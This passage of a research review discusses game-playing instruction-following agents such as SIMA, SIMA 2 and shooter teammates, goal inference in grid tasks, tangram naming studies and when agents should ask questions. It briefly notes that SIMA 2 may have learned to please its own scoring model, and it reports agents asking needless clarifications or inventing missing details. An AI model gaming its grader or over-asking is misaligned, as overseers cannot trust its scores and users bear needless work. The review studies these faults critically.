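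In the three research environments where Abi Raad and colleagues tested it, SIMA did noticeably worse without this adjustment, though still much better than the agent without commands. By contrast, Hu and Sadigh gained almost nothing by adding an instruction to a Hanabi agent that was already trained. The adjustment probably works for SIMA because the agent has already learned to respond to commands, so the adjustment only has to give them more weight.

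### Skills that carry over between games

To test whether practice in one game helps in another, the researchers trained a specialist agent for each of the seven environments. SIMA, which had trained on all seven, did significantly better than the specialist in every environment, and 67 percent better on average. That figure is relative, so a gain of this size over a specialist that completed 30 percent of its tasks would mean completing about 50 percent.

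SIMA also learned from far more examples in total, because each specialist learned only from its own game. The comparison therefore shows that examples from other games are useful, but not whether they are better than the same number of extra examples from the game itself. Jacob and colleagues could address that question in MiniRTS by matching the number of training games.

The researchers then trained agents on every environment except one and tested them on the one left out. These agents almost always did better than the agent without commands, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. They could go down a hill or pick out an object by its colour. They also benefited from the fact that the left mouse button grabs or uses things in most games.

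Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a destructive goat, provides the cleanest test of transfer because the image networks had not trained on pictures from it, as they had for some of the other held-out games. The agent that had not trained on the game did about as well as the specialist that had. The specialist was probably easier to match here because the researchers had relatively little data for the game. It was better at actions peculiar to Goat Simulator 3, while the other agent was better at skills that many games share.

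### A language model at the controls

SIMA learned its language from the commands in its training data, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in those commands, and it could not reply. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general language model that can also process images. The SIMA Team trained it to write its actions as text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The same text can also contain private reasoning or a message to the user.

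Most of the training examples came from people, again including setters and solvers. Human play doesn't come with written reasoning, so the researchers had a larger Gemini model add thoughts and dialogue to a small number of good examples. They also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general knowledge. Finally, the agent was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, each with a saved starting point, an instruction and a program to check for success.

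Gemini's knowledge lets the agent interpret commands that were not in the game data. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasoned that this meant the red house. It also followed commands in French, German and Mandarin, although its training in the games had been in English, and interpreted a picture of an axe and a tree as an instruction to chop down a tree. These are selected demonstrations without success rates, but they suggest that a new person could word commands less carefully.

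General knowledge alone isn't enough. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent, even after the researchers had refined the prompts. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the original SIMA and came close to the human rate. Since SIMA 2 also had more training data and reinforcement learning, the improvement can't all be due to Gemini.

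The comparison with humans somewhat favours the agent. People worked under the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and often failed because they started late or could not use the controls quickly enough. They did better without the limits. The agent remained weakest in areas such as combat and gathering resources.

However, the new tests were harder than those for SIMA. For some tasks, the agent had to stop after succeeding, and for others it had to complete a series of commands. Stopping matters because an agent that carries on may undo what it has just done.

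SIMA 2 also lost some of its general ability through training on games. Its scores were 8 percent lower than the original Gemini model's in programming, 15 percent lower in mathematics and nearly 20 percent lower in graduate-level science. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but the drop in science seems larger than that.

### Unfamiliar games and generated worlds

The SIMA Team kept two games out of training. One was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and the other was Minecraft, a game of mining and building. The Minecraft tests used 50 types of task from a benchmark called MineDojo. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA managed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26.

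For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed roughly 32 percent of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19 percent in Minecraft. The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. The SIMA Team considers its agent close to a human beginner but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

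ASKA is probably a better test than Minecraft of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game. ASKA only became available in June 2024, while Gemini could have learned about Minecraft from the large amount of material online. Even in Minecraft, the agent had to connect what it knew to a screen and controls it had never practised with.

The researchers also took SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, giving it commands as it played. The agent inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the mouse button.

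To test SIMA 2 in worlds that could not have been in its training data, the SIMA Team used Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a description and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could navigate to particular objects in realistic streets and landscapes. The team presents these as examples and gives no overall success rate.

All these tests varied the game world much more than the person giving instructions. The tasks in ASKA and Minecraft were fixed, and the people commanding the agent in The Gunk were its developers and knew what it could do. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says using the agent is more like collaborating with a companion than giving commands, but this is the developers' own impression. A fuller test would have strangers give commands in an unfamiliar game and judge the results,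 as the setters did in the Playhouse.

### When another model gives the commands

SIMA 2 has a short memory because processing a long history would make it too slow. On its own, it mostly follows the latest command. The SIMA Team therefore had Gemini Pro, running at a slower pace, monitor the game, keep a summary of what had happened, and send SIMA 2 its commands.

This also allowed the pair to follow a standing instruction. After a user said, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", the agent went left when asked to go right and closed the inventory when asked to keep it open. The pair also gathered materials and built a campfire by following a diagram.

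SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA on tasks that one Gemini model proposed to suit the current situation. Another Gemini model scored its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent then trained on these scored attempts. The score depended on the task description, so an agent that took "extinguish the campfire" to mean something easier would have scored badly, unless the scoring model made the same mistake.

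SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. The model that scored the tasks had also guided the training, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scored highly. A separate test, in which people directed the agent through a new game of ASKA, is more convincing. The version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

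After SIMA 2 trained on tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, it also improved on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, again according to the scoring model.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a SIMA 3 by December 2026, but newer Gemini models now do similar work. *Genie 4*, announced in October 2026, pairs a world generator with Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, the Gemini model watches the generated scene, divides a goal into steps, checks whether each action worked, and changes its plan when the user intervenes.

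The same month, four Gemini 4 agents finished Minecraft by defeating its final dragon. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that they had a single goal and no assigned roles, and took about 27 hours. They divided the work through the game's chat. The result shows that a current model can turn one short instruction into more than a day of coordinated play, whereas SIMA needed a new command every few seconds. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs, 2,783 in all, so their success doesn't measure how well they could play with a keyboard and mouse.

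### Voice commands in a commercial shooter

Players of commercial games can already talk to some AI teammates. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Arena Breakout: Infinite, a shooter from Tencent. Most such games offer a menu of fixed orders such as "attack" or "retreat", but this teammate accepts spoken commands that name a target, such as "take cover behind that tree".

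Software turns the player's speech into text. A small, fast language model then divides the text into separate commands and identifies the action and target in each. From "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot", the model extracts an order to move to the red door and labels the second part as being about the player.

The small model also has to detect commands it cannot handle. During training, Wei and colleagues gave it such commands, including ones that depend on earlier conversation, and rewarded it for spreading its probabilities evenly over the possible actions. With four possible actions, each would ideally get 25 percent. In a game, the system carries out confident interpretations immediately and passes the rest to a larger language model, which writes a short Python program from ready-made functions for actions such as moving, attacking and opening doors.

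The system then looks for the object the player means. It compares the player's description with labels for everything in the scene, and with pictures if the labels aren't enough. It also takes into account where the player is standing and looking. The best match for "that tree" may be too far away, and a nearer one may be in the wrong direction, so the system picks the object that best fits the description, distance and direction together. The game's own control program then carries out the action, and the teammate answers aloud.

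SIMA finds objects by looking at the screen, but this teammate relies on a database of each object's position, size, direction and places to take cover. The database makes precise commands easier to carry out, but the developers would need a similar one before they could use the system in another game.

Wei and colleagues built a test set by inviting players to use the teammate and give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At least two experienced players reviewed the failures and supplied the correct action. This produced 2,550 commands from 100 sessions. The test covers ordinary players' own wording in a familiar game, almost the reverse of the ASKA test. For the successful commands, the correct answer is presumably whatever the teammate did, so another system may be marked down for a different but equally good response.

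Some teammates also act without waiting for a command. PUBG Ally, which the game company KRAFTON developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA for the shooter PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS, understands speech and text but decides for itself when to search for equipment, fight or move. A player who says "search that house" can't tell from the result whether the teammate obeyed or was going there anyway. Finding out requires a comparison with an agent that receives no commands, like the one Abi Raad and colleagues used. Such comparisons are scarce for commercial systems. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a few hundred people tried Ubisoft's voice-controlled Teammates prototype, but that no results from controlled tests are available.

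## Incomplete instructions, and what an agent must infer about the person giving them

A player who says "take cover behind that tree" tells a teammate what to do but leaves them to work out which tree. People often leave out more, such as why they want something or what else they will need. An agent can then understand every word and still bring the wrong thing, just as a Hanabi player can take a hint literally and miss what the teammate meant by it.

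Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, test this with a task called Instruction Inference. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In the task, a person and an assistant share a grid of walls, locked doors, keys and gems. The person wants a particular gem but never says which. They walk a few squares and make a single request, and the assistant has to fetch keys or open doors for them. A key opens only doors of its own colour and works only once.

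The task has 20 scenarios. Eight requests are clear, six leave out something the assistant needs to know, and six can be read in more than one way. The person is simulated, so every assistant responds to the same movements and words.

### From a red key to a gem

One example shows the whole chain of inference. The grid has eight rows and eight columns, both numbered from 0, starting at the top left. The person starts at row 3, column 6, or (3, 6), walks left to (3, 2), and stops beside a red door. They ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" The assistant is at (0, 4). There are four gems:

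| Gem | Locked doors in the way |
|---|---|
| (0, 7) | none |
| (7, 2) | none |
| (7, 7) | yellow |
| (7, 0) | red, then yellow |

The person walked left, away from the two gems in the right-hand column. They could still be heading for the gem at (7, 2), but an open passage leads down to it from where they stopped, so they wouldn't need a key. Only the gem at (7, 0) explains the request. A yellow door also blocks the way to that gem, so the person will need a yellow key, which they haven't mentioned.

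The assistant therefore collects the red key at (0, 0) and the yellow key at (1, 0), and passes both to the person. The person unlocks the two doors and takes the gem. Counting one step per square, the assistant's trip takes 14 steps, while fetching the red key alone would take 12. Going back for the yellow key later would take at least 18 more steps.

In this example, the request alone would have been enough to identify the gem, because only one gem is behind a red door. Solving the example takes route planning at least as much as insight into the person. The person's movement matters more in another scenario, where they ask for "the red key" and there are two, one behind a blue door. The person is walking towards a blue key, which suggests that they plan to open a blue door and a red one on the way to a gem. The assistant should bring the red key it can already reach.

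### Combining words and movements

Saad and colleagues adapted their grids from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, whose own assistant calculates the inference explicitly. For each possible goal, it computes

P(goal | moves, request) ∝ P(goal) · P(moves | goal) · P(request | goal)

The first term on the right treats all gems as equally likely. The second comes from a planner that works out how someone who wanted a given gem would move, allowing for mistakes. The third comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the person's words would be if they had planned a route to that gem. The cooking agent that inferred its partner's task updated its beliefs in a similar way, but only from the partner's behaviour.

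The assistant has to leave its own past actions out of this calculation. If it treated having stood still as evidence, it might conclude that the person wanted a gem they could reach without help.

On 30 problems, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the words and the movements. It gave 0.55 with the words alone and 0.31 with the movements alone, little better than the 0.25 expected from picking one of four gems at random. The 100 people who judged the same problems gave an average of 0.67. In these grids, most of the information was in the request, but the movements added a good deal.

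### Two prompts, three models and 52 people

Saad and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B to make the inference, and tried two prompts with each model. The commonsense prompt contained the rules and two solved problems, including the one above, with a map of each grid before, during and after play. The worked-examples prompt contained seven solved requests with step-by-step reasoning but no maps. It also added rules, such as checking every answer against the current grid.

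For comparison, 52 students with backgrounds in science and technology took the assistant's role in 10 scenarios each. They read almost the same material as the models given the commonsense prompt, but saw the example grids as animations.

The table shows three of the measures: how often the assistant identified the right gem, how its actions compared with the most efficient ones, and how often it gave a complete plan, including the person's next moves, in the right order.

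| Assistant | Right gem | Best actions | Right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, commonsense | 50% | 55.0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, commonsense | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, commonsense | 5% | 30.4% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, worked examples | 30% | 51.3% | 30% |
| People | 80.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

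Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people when the models had the worked examples. That comparison favours the models, because people saw only two solved problems. With nearly the same information as people, all three models identified the right gem less often. The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 85 percent is 17 of 20 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62 to 97 percent.

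A more serious problem is that four of the seven worked examples use the same requests, word for word, as four of the test scenarios, and appear to describe the same situations. One is the request for "the red key" when there is a second red key behind a blue door. Only 56 percent of people identified the right gem in that scenario, their worst result, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 solved it after reading what looks like the answer.

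This overlap can't explain all of GPT-4o's improvement. Even if GPT-4o got all four scenarios with repeated requests right, it must have got 13 of the other 16 right, compared with at most 10 of those with the commonsense prompt. DeepSeek-R1 went from 12 correct scenarios to 16, so the four repeated requests could account for its whole improvement.

Many of the models' mistakes came from taking instructions too literally. When asked to "unlock this red door", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the commonsense prompt often ignored a blue door on the way to the same gem. When the person needed two red keys but asked for one, DeepSeek-R1 fetched only the nearer key under both prompts and wrongly stated that walls blocked the other. Gemma usually carried out the literal request and planned nothing further. Newer models would probably do better, but the task doesn't yet show how they would handle a real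 person, whose movements may be less orderly than the simulated person's.

### Names that only two people share

A partner who has worked with someone for a while can also learn that person's particular way of talking. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for this in a game with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no obvious names. Both players see a board of 20 pieces. One describes a target piece, and the other tries to pick it out. A correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and the players swap roles after each success.

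Because the same pieces keep coming up, people shorten their long descriptions of them to names like "the batman". Psychologists call such a name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular people. It resembles a convention, but a new partner wouldn't know it.

Wang and colleagues compared existing games played by 42 pairs of people with games played by 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. Each agent saw images of the board and kept the full history of its game. People succeeded in 99.8 percent of rounds and agents in 95.0 percent.

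Two players who use the same words may have adapted to each other, or they may both have chosen words that anyone would use for that shape. To separate these explanations, the researchers made artificial pairs from the recordings. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another in which the players described the same shape at about the same stage of the game. The speakers in an artificial pair had therefore both played the game, but not with each other. One might call a shape "the batman" while the other calls it "the arms-up guy". If overlap in wording depends on shared history, it should be lower in the artificial pairs than in the real ones.

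Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared by both players were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among the agents, the average share of such turns was 97.9 percent in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial pairs.

This measure could hardly have detected adaptation between agents, though. Their turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost every turn contained some shared wording, which left no room for real pairs to score higher. Description length is better evidence. When a piece was the target a second time, people's descriptions shrank from 29 words to 15 on average, while the agents' went from 72 to 69. The agents were also more likely to fail in later rounds, when a shared history should have helped them most.

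Nothing in the game rewarded brevity. The instructions for people didn't ask for it either, but people find long descriptions tiring. Other language models did invent shorthand in the alien-treatment game when every character used up time, so the result probably reflects the agents' incentives more than their abilities. The agents also had fewer chances to adapt. A session ended as soon as an agent revealed the written tag that identified a piece, and each piece used as a target was the target only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

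A full description helps a stranger more than a private name does, but a regular partner then has to read 70 words every time. An assistant that follows requests mainly needs to understand someone else's shorthand. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hua and Artzi in which models could follow a partner's increasingly brief language even though they did not shorten their own. The tangram study paired agents only with agents, so it did not test this with people.

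### When a question is worth asking

The assistants in the Instruction Inference task had to guess, because the simulated person could not answer questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also left asking questions to future work. In most real settings an agent can ask, but it must decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a calculation. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out given what it believes now, and how well it could expect to do after hearing the answer to a question q. The difference is the value of the question:

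VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) · V(beliefs after that answer) − V(beliefs now)

Here V is the expected result of the best available action. The agent subtracts a penalty c for the user's time and effort from the value of each question, then asks the question with the largest remaining value. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the agent acts without asking.

Suppose success is worth R points and failure nothing, the agent's best guess has probability p of being right, and asking one question would reveal the right answer but deduct c points. Acting now earns pR on average and asking earns R − c, so the agent should act once p exceeds 1 − c/R. This threshold rises with R, so tasks with different rewards need different thresholds. If a question deducts 0.05 points, the agent should guess an animal worth 1 point when it is 95 percent sure, but keep asking about a medical diagnosis worth 10 points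 until it is 99.5 percent sure.

Dong and colleagues compared this rule with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a fixed level of confidence. For these alternatives, they searched for the best setting at each cost. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
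|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0, by asking nothing |

The rule did well when the penalty for asking a question was low, even against alternatives tuned with hindsight. At the highest penalty, it still asked questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. The model may have overestimated how much it would learn, since its stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty themselves and did not measure how much questions bothered people.

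A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' problems, the person asks for a red door to be opened when there are two, and the assistant opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. In the example with the red and yellow keys, asking whether the person also wanted the yellow key could have saved the assistant at most two steps. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a benchmark that applies this idea. A solver computes how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stays unknown, and the tests include facts that make no difference to the plan.

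### Agents that ask too much or too little

Recent experiments suggest that language models often misjudge when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and uses another language model to review the agents' questions. In trials where agents asked questions, the reviewing model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent and that Gemini models had asked for too little in 31 percent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises other benchmarks, which found that models ask less than they should as conversations get longer, and that agents using software tools tend to invent missing details.

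Saad and colleagues' results point to the same difficulty. Their agents also had to label each request as clear or unclear, and the published rates imply that GPT-4o with the commonsense prompt labelled all 20 as unclear. An assistant that questioned the person whenever it applied that label would have asked about all eight clear requests, and with the worked examples it would still have asked about five of them.

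Training can improve this judgement. Li and colleagues reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer. They add a separate reward for asking only when the request is ambiguous. An agent trained by another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague requests and correctly decided whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases. The second figure is more useful because an agent that always asks would score 100 percent on the first.

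There is a good case for acting on a confident guess. People keep requests short because they expect the listener to use the context, and an assistant that asks about every gap makes them do the work they were trying to avoid. Asking more questions also doesn't always improve the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, reports that excess questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets what the agent gains from asking.

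Asking questions becomes more valuable when the agent doesn't know the person or can't undo a mistake. *PACT* (2026) compared robot assistants that could ask with others that always acted on what they inferred. Those that asked were generally more consistent at working out what the person wanted, especially when the person, the surroundings or both changed from one day to the next. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) stresses that an agent that uses a software tool too early may do something irreversible.

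In the grid, an assistant that picks up an unnecessary key loses a few steps, but one that opens the wrong door uses up the key. In one scenario, the person asks for help with "the blue door there" when there are two blue doors, and a few participants opened the wrong one. The worked example with the same request mentions only one accessible blue key, so that mistake could have put the gem out of reach.

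An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes from asking and from failing to notice that anything is missing. For example, "I'll open the blue door next to the red one" takes a moment to hear, and the person needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. They can then object before the agent reaches the door.
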